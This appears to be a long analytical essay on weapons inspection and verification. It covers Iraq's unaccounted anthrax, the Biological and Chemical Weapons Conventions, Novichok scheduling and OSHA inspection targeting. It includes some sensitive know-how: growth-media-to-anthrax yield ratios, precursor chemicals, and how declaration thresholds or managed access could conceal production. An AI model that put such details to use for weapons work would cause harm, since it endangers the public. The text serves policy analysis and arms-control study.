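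| Source of the estimate | Total anthrax production, litres |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM, from missing growth media | 15,000–25,000 |
| UNSCOM, from available equipment | 22,000–39,000 |
| UNMOVIC, declared amount plus suspected production in January 1991 | about 15,400 |

UNSCOM's figures are estimates of what Iraq could have made. To make that much, Iraq would have had to use the missing growth media to grow anthrax, or run fermenters that it said had stood idle.

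UNMOVIC had more specific grounds for its estimate. It had information that Iraq had held 7,000 litres more biological agent during the war than it declared. The fermenters at Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, and at a vaccine plant could have made about that much anthrax in the first two weeks of January 1991. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at the vaccine plant, and an Iraqi scientist said that the fermenters there had been running at the time.

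Making the suspected 7,000 litres of anthrax would have taken only 140 kg of yeast extract, one of the growth media. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of media, and UNMOVIC could account for the total only to within a few per cent. UNSCOM had also supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kg of media whose components nobody had identified. UNMOVIC concluded that asking Iraq more questions about yeast extract would probably not make the figures more precise. The suspected anthrax was small enough to fall within the accounting error, as a few bombs' worth of plutonium can in a large processing plant.

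Iraq said it had about 3,400 litres of anthrax left after filling its weapons. Adding the suspected further 7,000 litres gives roughly the 10,000 litres that UNMOVIC thought Iraq had moved from Al Hakam for the war. Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining stock at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC doubted this because staff were then busy removing signs of the weapons programme and expecting inspectors at any time. It said there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

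Each step in this argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Iraq had to have made the extra anthrax, moved the stock, not brought it back for destruction, and not destroyed it somewhere else or later. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance that all 10,000 litres survived would be 41%. UNMOVIC did not settle the last step, and asked Iraq for proof if it had destroyed the anthrax later than declared.

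### Why Iraq could not close the account

According to Iraq, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of its weapons industry, ordered the weapons' secret destruction in early July 1991. Officials later explained that the weapons would have complicated and prolonged the inspections, but the secrecy prolonged them far more. The secrecy also violated the resolution, which required Iraq to destroy the weapons under international supervision.

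Iraq said it had destroyed most of the records too. Physical evidence could confirm parts of its account but not the quantities. UNSCOM detected live anthrax at the declared disposal site, which showed that Iraq had dumped some there, but not how much or when. Iraq said it had filled 150 bombs with anthrax or botulinum toxin, but inspectors recovered three intact biological bomb bodies and fragments of 20 others. Samples from destroyed missile warheads suggested that at least seven had contained anthrax, though Iraq had declared five.

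Iraq tried again in early 2003. According to Arab News' *Iraq Disarmament Progresses as US Weighs Its War Options* (2003), its workers dug up bomb fragments, and its officials promised a way to measure the anthrax and VX nerve agent they said they had destroyed. UNMOVIC was unsure whether investigating the anthrax disposal site with advanced technology would settle the matter.

The inspectors had good reason not to take Iraq's word for the rest. Until July 1995 Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme, and it had disguised Al Hakam as a civilian plant. Kamal defected that August, and Iraq then handed over boxes of weapons documents that had been stored at his chicken farm. The documents helped the inspectors but also made it harder to believe that other records were gone. Iraq had supplied a biological programme report for 1990, so UNMOVIC argued that reports for 1989 and 1991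 should exist too.

Iraq's declaration of December 2002 made things worse by leaving out about 650 kg of growth media, enough to produce about 5,000 litres of anthrax. The omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report. In February 2003 Iraq admitted importing the media but said it had already counted them as lost. The omission could have been concealment or a clumsy attempt to tidy the accounts.

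### From "unaccounted for" to "still there"

In October 2002 President George W. Bush said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "likely produced" two to four times the biological agents it had admitted to. He called this a "massive stockpile" that had never been accounted for. UNSCOM's figures were for what Iraq could have produced, so Bush had presented possible production as likely production, and then as an existing stock.

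Material can be unaccounted for because someone hid it, because the original estimate was too high, because someone used or destroyed it without recording it, or because it decayed. UNMOVIC expected that 39 missing tonnes of an ingredient for the nerve agent soman would have become unusable after 12 years. It also thought that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would be inactive. Anthrax was a more serious concern because properly stored spores could have survived.

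A material balance can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone has to search for the material and, if they find nothing, decide what that means.

### What an empty search should do to a belief

Suppose, for illustration, that a government is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and that a search would have a 60% chance of finding them if they existed. In 100 such cases, Iraq has weapons in 90. The search finds them in 54 of these and misses them in 36. It also finds nothing in the 10 cases without weapons. So if the search finds nothing, the chance that Iraq has weapons is 36 out of 46, or about 78%.

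More generally, if P is the initial probability, D is the detection probability and k is the number of independent searches that find nothing:

probability of weapons = P × (1 − D)^k / [P × (1 − D)^k + (1 − P)]

After three empty searches, the probability falls to about 37%. A government that started at only 50% would be at 6%. Two governments can therefore read the same inspection reports, reason correctly from them and still disagree about whether the weapons exist.

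The calculation assumes that searches can fail only by bad luck. But some governments reported that Iraq made biological agents in sets of trucks, and others suspected underground factories. UNMOVIC found no such factories, but said its inspectors might have missed a hidden entrance or arrived after Iraq had dismantled a plant. Suppose the government divides its 90% into a 60% chance of weapons that inspectors could find and a 30% chance of weapons hidden too well for any search. The middle column of the table shows the result.

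| Empty searches | Every stock can be found | 30-point chance of perfect concealment | No search can find anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 3 | 37% | 77% | 90% |
| 6 | 4% | 75% | 90% |

In the middle column, the probability can never fall below 75%, however many searches find nothing, and in the last column it doesn't change. Someone who explains every empty search by saying that Iraq must have hidden the weapons better is treating the detection probability as zero. That might be right for some weapons, but if so, inspections could not have settled whether they existed.

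Some people go further and treat an empty search as proof of concealment, so their confidence that weapons exist rises above 90%. This is inconsistent, because if finding nothing raises their confidence, finding something would have to lower it. The confidence levels that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the confidence held before the search.

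Repeating the same kind of search does little about perfect concealment, but better information can help inspectors find weapons they would otherwise miss. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to CNN (2003).

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

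After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, which searched from May 2003 to September 2004. It could go anywhere in occupied Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found secret laboratories with equipment suitable for weapons research, but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

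The group's final report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, most of them in July. Before the war, American intelligence agencies had thought that Iraq probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. The searchers found a few old chemical munitions that had escaped destruction, and expected that more might turn up. They found no credible indications that Iraq had resumed making such munitions. They found no stocks of biological agents and no mobile factories.

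The group still had to infer much of this from a lack of evidence, but its search was far more likely than the earlier ones to find any weapons that existed. If it had a 95% chance of finding a large stockpile, finding none would have cut the 37% in the example to about 3%.

The report judged that Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, and that Iraq had kept the expertise and equipment for biological weapons research until 2003. It found that senior Iraqi officials considered Iran their principal enemy. Saddam might have wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, so Iraq's evasiveness was weaker evidence of a stockpile than it seemed.

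### Who should bear the remaining doubt

UNMOVIC wrote that "the onus is clearly on Iraq". The case for this was strong. Iraq knew what it had made, controlled the people who had made it, and had lied about it for years. It had also created much of the uncertainty by destroying the weapons in secret. If inspectors had given Iraq the benefit of the doubt, other governments would have learned that they could get through inspections by destroying their records.

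But a state can meet this burden of proof only if the proof exists. Iraq could have allowed private interviews or named more of its weapons scientists. It listed fewer than 132 experts for its whole chemical programme, while UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 at one establishment. By 2003, though, it was too late to supervise the destruction of what Iraq had burned in 1991.

An impossible burden of proof also weakens the incentive to disarm. If a state faces the same punishment whether it disarms or is caught with weapons, it gains nothing by disarming, even if inspectors are very likely to catch violations.

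The alternative was to watch Iraq closely for years instead of trying to account for every litre. France and Russia had favoured easing the sanctions, while the United States and Britain insisted on the original disarmament obligations. UNMOVIC thought stronger monitoring might provide "compensation and confidence" where it could not resolve an old issue.

The anthrax figures support this approach. Two Iraqi facilities together held over two tonnes of yeast extract, enough for about 100,000 litres of anthrax at UNMOVIC's ratio. Even if Iraq had accounted for every missing kilogram from 1991, inspectors would still have needed to monitor what it did with those two tonnes. Al Hakam had gone from construction to producing over 27,000 litres of biological agents in two years. Inspectors with regular access could have looked for signs of a new plant on that scale, checked inventories of fermenters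 and dryers, and traced imports.

Monitoring would have been much less effective against an existing stock of anthrax, because Iraq could have kept it in storage without building or importing anything. Monitoring also depended on continued access, and Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. Lifting sanctions would have removed one of Iraq's main reasons to let them stay.

Given what the Iraq Survey Group found, monitoring would probably have contained the danger for as long as inspectors had access. The old stockpiles were gone, and Iraq was left mostly with expertise and equipment that it would have had to use to make new weapons. Governments couldn't be sure of this in March 2003, but UNMOVIC had already told them that more work on the yeast extract accounts was unlikely to help.

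## Biological and chemical weapons: bans that depend on purpose

UN inspectors in Iraq tried to trace yeast extract because it can be used to grow anthrax, but vaccine makers buy it too. Most ingredients of a biological or chemical weapon have ordinary uses, so the treaties that ban these weapons define them by purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from holding germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this kind of definition a general purpose criterion.

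### Why the drafters banned purposes

A list of forbidden weapons would have been easier to check, but governments had already seen a narrow rule fail. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this rule technically allowed Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres, because German troops released the gas from canisters.

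The general purpose criterion covers both chlorine and newly invented nerve agents. A list of forbidden chemicals could hardly have included chlorine, which cities use to clean their water, and it would have left out any nerve agent invented after it was written.

Because the ban depends on purpose, the same chemical can be legal in one place and illegal in another. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026, Britain told the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that a Ukrainian investigation had shown Russian forces using riot control agents on the battlefield (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). In such cases, an investigator can infer the purpose from where the gas was found.

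The purpose is much harder to see inside a factory. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as War on the Rocks notes. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and is one chemical step from mustard gas. The quantity can indicate the purpose, since a small ink company has no use for hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol. Quantity is a much weaker clue for bacteria, because they multiply.

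### Why some technologies are harder to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe use two variables, distinguishability and integration, to try to explain why states have managed to control some technologies with civilian uses and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about matters they have no need to know about when integration is high.

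How easy it is to tell military from civilian technology can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were on large, well-known launch pads. The United States then stopped asking for inspections.

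Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, and nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted nuclear inspections.

They put modern biotechnology in the "dead zone", where military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and the technology is highly integrated, and chemical weapons in a zone where inspections are workable. Yet their own table gives the two technologies the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. They attribute the difference to chemical weapons' niche role in armed forces, but they describe biological weapons as niche too. The two variables therefore explain why both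 bans are hard to check, but not why only the chemical ban got inspectors.

Differences in quantity probably matter more. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, so a limit on quantity can catch it. In 1993 the United States and Russia also held huge stocks of chemical weapons whose destruction inspectors could watch, while no country had declared a comparable stock of biological weapons.

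### What else the inspector learns

An inspector who could go anywhere in a factory and test anything would usually find out what it makes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states often refuse such access. A deal has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can use the information to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible.

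They build a model of a state that is tempted to arm in secret. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the state can be persuaded to comply if:

chance that cheating ends the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying

The value of the deal is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, since this is the most that anyone can offer as a reward for complying. Suppose that an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success in a given period, that success is worth 10, and that trying costs 0.2. The expected net gain from an attempt is then 0.8. If the deal is worth 4, an attempt must have at least a 20% chance of ending the deal to deter cheating. In the model, a successful attempt always ends the deal because everyone sees the new weapons at once. Success therefore accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, and monitoring has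 to catch about 11% of failed attempts to supply the rest. If the deal is worth only 2, monitoring has to catch a third of them.

Satellites may be enough to monitor missile silos, but inspectors probably have to go inside a germ laboratory. Giving them that access also improves the monitoring side's prospects in a war. If it improves them enough, that side would do better to break the deal and attack.

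Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several disputes. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

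The model suits battleships better than biological weapons. It assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but searches for biological weapons produce many. It also assumes that nobody can hide a finished weapon. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

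### VEREX and the trial inspections

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts to examine verification as a purely technical problem. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 possible measures, including declarations, satellite images, surveys of scientific publications, interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring by instruments. The experts asked how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets.

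They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some combinations might be useful. For example, a satellite image might show a new building with heavy ventilation. The owner might declare it an animal vaccine plant, and an audit could then show whether the plant had ever sold any vaccine. This combination works well for exposing a fake vaccine plant, but less well for detecting secret weapons work at a real one.

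Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain ran practice inspections at pharmaceutical and research sites. The British trials suggested that a team could check a site's purpose without seeing its most valuable secrets. But none of the hosts was hiding a weapons programme, so the trials gave better evidence of how intrusive inspections would be than of how often they would detect a violation.

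The United States, Britain and Russia had a more realistic test when they agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites. Western visitors saw equipment at former Biopreparat plants that they thought had no good civilian explanation. Russian visitors made a similar claim about an American plant owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on access to military sites, and the visits stopped after 1994.

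### The protocol that the United States rejected

Formal negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Each state would declare its main biodefence sites, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random. It could also investigate a suspected violation, subject to a vote by its executive council.

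On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch or deter a violator, who could work at an undeclared site or behind a legitimate business, but would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The United States expected to bear much of the burden because it had the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries regarded as unfair restrictions on peaceful trade.

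That September the *New York Times* reported that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The staff made harmless bacteria similar to anthrax to learn how easily a hostile group could do the same unnoticed. American officials considered this legal because its purpose was defensive, though an American inspector would probably have called the same plant in Iran a weapons programme.

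European governments mostly supported the protocol. They thought it would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not claim it would catch every violator. If a state left a laboratory off its declaration, finding the laboratory would be enough to establish a breach, without proof of what it was for. A falsely accused state would also have a way to clear its name.

Mahley was probably right that a careful violator could have passed random visits. But the declarations would have turned part of the argument about purpose into a question of fact, and the convention still has no way to do this. Since 1987 its members have been supposed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Many don't send one, and nobody inspects the sites to check the reports that are sent. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work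 in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. The UN Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation, and there was no standing inspectorate to send instead.

### The working group and AI

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. After its ninth session, in August 2026, the group has only five days of negotiation left before it has to finish its report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates made progress on a body to review new science and technology but were still arguing about export controls, as they had been in 2001.

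The session ended with a brief procedural report, and by 27 August the draft of the main report had reached its seventh revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Even if the group meets its December 2026 deadline, it will only produce recommendations to a review conference in 2027, and governments would still have to negotiate any system of inspections.

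The United States has shown new interest in verification, although not in the old protocol. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could help by comparing scientific papers, equipment orders, satellite images and declarations from thousands of sites. It could flag, for example, a company that claims to make vaccines and buys large fermenters but never sells a vaccine.

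It would also produce many false alarms, because real violators are rare. If, to use invented numbers, 20,000 sites worldwide did relevant work and the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would list about 200 innocent sites. Developers would struggle to improve its accuracy, because they have few known weapons programmes to train or test it on. Someone would still have to visit every site on the list, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

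AI may also make disclosure riskier. A War on the Rocks article about monitoring AI development warns that software that detects violations can also infer other things from harmless-looking data. A drug company that accepts a report on its purchases today might regret it in five years, when a rival government's software could use the report to work out the company's production methods.

### Lists and thresholds for chemicals

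The chemical convention has the same kind of definition, but its members also accept routine inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

The drafters kept the general purpose criterion for the ban itself, then added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what states must declare and where inspectors go. A chemical on none of the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

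| Category | Examples | Sites declare above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
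| Other chemical production facilities | Most synthetic organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

An inspector at a thiodiglycol plant can compare the plant's records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals without having to guess the owner's intentions. If the owner has declared 40 tonnes and the records show 70, the state has to explain the difference.

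The thresholds spare thousands of small businesses from paperwork, but a state could also use them to hide production. Ten sites that each made 29 tonnes of phosgene a year would together produce 290 tonnes, and none would have to declare it. If the phosgene were for weapons, the state would be violating the convention, but inspectors would have no routine reason to visit.

Verification worked best on weapons that states admitted to having. OPCW inspectors watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying its stock in July 2023. As with Iraq's nuclear declaration, it remained unclear whether states had declared everything.

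### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any member of the convention can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the accused state must let the inspectors in.

The inspected state may limit what inspectors see through managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The hosts can lock away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict chemical tests to a check for scheduled chemicals. They can also let the inspectors into only some of the rooms, provided that the inspectors choose which. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick ten. If four rooms contain evidence, the inspectors have a 70% chance of entering at least one of them. If only one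 does, the chance is 25%. The hosts can also delay entry by keeping the team outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country, though the team can watch vehicles leaving.

Companies had good reason to want such limits. Vaynman and Volpe report that industry pressed for them during the negotiations to protect trade secrets.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the government looks foolish, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile a first request looks. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but probably not many. For example, if a violator thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will request an inspection and a 70% chance that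 inspectors would then find something, it would put its chance of being caught this way at 1.4%.

### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, made the programme public in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, but the drafters did not list the agents in its schedules. Governments later hesitated to add them, partly because listing them would reveal to others which chemicals to make.

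In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Six months later someone used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

The attack was illegal whatever the schedules listed, because the general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical used as a poison weapon. But verification had a gap, because factories did not have to report Novichok agents as scheduled chemicals and inspectors did not routinely look for them. The instruments that OPCW teams take to industrial sites can run in a mode that reports only matches with an approved library of scheduled chemicals and related compounds. This mode keeps the company's other products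 confidential, but inspectors using it would miss any weapon that isn't in the library.

In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added several families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that OPCW laboratories found was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the schedule.

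In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain says it is highly likely that Russia poisoned Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin that is not on the schedules either. Britain wants members to update the verification system, including through a review conference in 2028. Longer schedules would help, but a chemist can usually alter a molecule in less time than the 193 member governments need to amend the treaty.

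### Which chemical plants to visit

In a typical year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 (70%) at "other chemical production facilities", which make chemicals that are not on any schedule.

India, China, Iran and several other countries have argued that inspectors should concentrate on plants that handle scheduled chemicals rather than other chemical plants, because the convention ranks chemicals by risk. The United States and many European governments reply that some of these other plants have flexible equipment that could switch to making weapons. They also point out that there are over 4,000 such plants, so an average one receives a visit about once every 25 years. The roughly 200 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection each receive a visit about once every five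 years.

Each side is right about some of the plants. Many make a single bulk product such as methanol or urea and would be nearly useless for weapons. Others make small batches of pesticides or drug ingredients in corrosion-resistant reactors and switch products every few weeks. The average risk for the whole category is therefore a poor guide to the risk from either kind.

The OPCW chooses among these plants partly at random, giving more weight to sites with features that matter for weapons and trying to spread visits fairly around the world. Suppose 400 of 4,000 plants are flexible. If every plant had the same chance of selection, about 17 of the 169 visits would go to flexible ones. If each flexible plant were five times as likely to be chosen as each of the others, about 60 would. But the weighting is limited by the declarations, which describe a plant's products in broad categories.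 The convention also allows states to suggest which plants to visit, but its members have never agreed how this would work.

A limit on visits to each country has the opposite effect. In one year, inspectors may visit a country's Schedule 3 and other plants no more than 20 times, or three times plus 5% of the number of these plants it has declared, whichever is lower. A country with 20 such plants can receive up to four visits, enough for a fifth of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, enough for only 2%. Nuclear safeguards instead concentrated inspections in countries with large civil industries, but neither system's rule measured how likely a country was to cheat.

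### Scoring the treaties

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses scores for the verification provisions of 31 agreements, on a scale from 0 to 100, to examine whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. The scores came from a two-day research event on arms control and AI that the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, held in April 2026.

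| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties classed as high-risk scored 13.97 points more on average than low-risk ones. The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the clearest exceptions. It deals with weapons that could kill millions, but it scores about a third as much as START I.

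Each score combines six variables. Wan and colleagues give weights of 2.0 each to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors get, and 1.5 each to whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means, such as satellites, count for less because Wan and colleagues consider them part of a treaty's institutional structure.

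The order of importance is reasonable, but nothing in the data shows that access should count for 2.0 rather than 1.5 or 3.0. Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one treaty scores 80 for access and 20 for coverage, and another scores 40 and 70. With weights of 2.0 and 1.5, the first treaty ranks higher, by 190 to 185. With equal weights, the second ranks higher, by 110 to 100. Wan and colleagues provide an online tool that lets users change the weights, which is a good way to find out which rankings depend on them. Reporting the scores to two decimal places still makes them look far more exact than they are.

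The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what happens in practice. A right to request challenge inspections counts the same even if no state uses it. A treaty could also score highly for thorough inspections of the wrong feature.

The 13.97-point gap is weak evidence that danger leads governments to accept stricter checks. The three highest scores all belong to treaties between Washington and Moscow. Both governments had missiles, and each wanted to count the other's. Wan and colleagues attribute strict checks more to this political balance than to the danger of the weapons. The biological convention had to suit far more governments, most of which had no biological weapons to trade away and many of which had companies to protect.

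## Workplace and pollution inspections: measured evidence on where effort goes

Labour and pollution inspectors get better feedback than arms inspectors, who rarely learn how many weapons they missed. This is because workplaces keep injury records and instruments can measure smoke when no inspector is present. Researchers can therefore compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones to estimate how much good the inspections did and whether other inspections would have done more.

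Injury records are still a proxy for the "safe and healthful working conditions" that American law is meant to ensure. A factory where workers inhale silica dust can go for years without a recorded injury. But most people agree that a safe workplace has few serious injuries, so this proxy tracks its target better than most proxies in arms control do.

### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

From 1999 to 2014 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, chose many of its inspections by injury rate. Each year it put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on their list, so software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery as an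 experiment. It compared two groups from the lists of 2001 to 2010: 6,977 cases in which the lottery selected a workplace and 9,164 in which it did not.

The lottery solves a problem with simple before-and-after comparisons. If 1,000 identical workplaces each average five serious injuries a year, about 70 of them will have nine or more in a given year by luck alone. Most of those will do better the next year whether or not anyone inspects them, so inspecting all 70 would appear to reduce injuries even if it had no effect.

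The selected workplaces had about 4% fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years. This understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the selected workplaces and eventually inspected 28% of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

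Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the research, interprets the results more cautiously in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Using the original analysis plan and a sample of 13,251 workplaces, it reports a 3% reduction in injuries at the workplaces selected for inspection, with a 7% probability of seeing a difference that large if inspections had no effect. It estimates that inspections prevented an average of 0.8 injuries each, without adjusting for later inspections of the unselected workplaces. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. They found an improvement only in the following year.

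Inspections probably prevent injuries, but how many and for how long is uncertain. Even the lower estimate, 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection, would make them worthwhile. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

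Johnson, Levine and Toffel then estimated, in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), what OSHA could have achieved by sending the same number of inspectors to different workplaces. They trained one machine-learning model to predict how many injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many injuries an inspection would prevent. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces with the second model, and nearly as many with the first. The benefits were similar when they trained the models only on data up to 2006 and used them to choose among workplaces on later lists, so the gains did not depend on data OSHA would have lacked at the time. They estimated that better targeting could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

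Part of this gain probably comes from visiting larger workplaces, since OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate and the models ranked them by number of injuries. A workshop with 50 employees and 12 injuries per 100 workers a year has six injuries annually, while a plant with 1,000 employees and 5 per 100 has 50. Preventing a tenth of the plant's injuries would avoid five a year, almost as many as the workshop has in total. But a worker at the workshop is more than twice as likely to be injured. Whether OSHA should favour the plant depends on whether the law is meant to minimise total injuries or to protect each worker from unusually high risk, and the phrase "safe and healthful" is compatible with either aim.

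The inspections seem to have reduced injuries only at the workplaces inspected. A workplace just above the cutoff for the primary list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. In the deterrence model from the opening section, a higher chance of detection should have made employers above the cutoff more careful. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year. Employers can't respond to a threat they don't know about, so this result is weak evidence against deterrence by inspections that employers expect.

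### Extra visits to factories in Gujarat

An experienced regulator may already know which sites are worst without using machine learning. Researchers tested the value of this knowledge in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has strict pollution limits but too few qualified inspectors to enforce them everywhere.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 was to get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 received the extra visits. The treated plants received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479.

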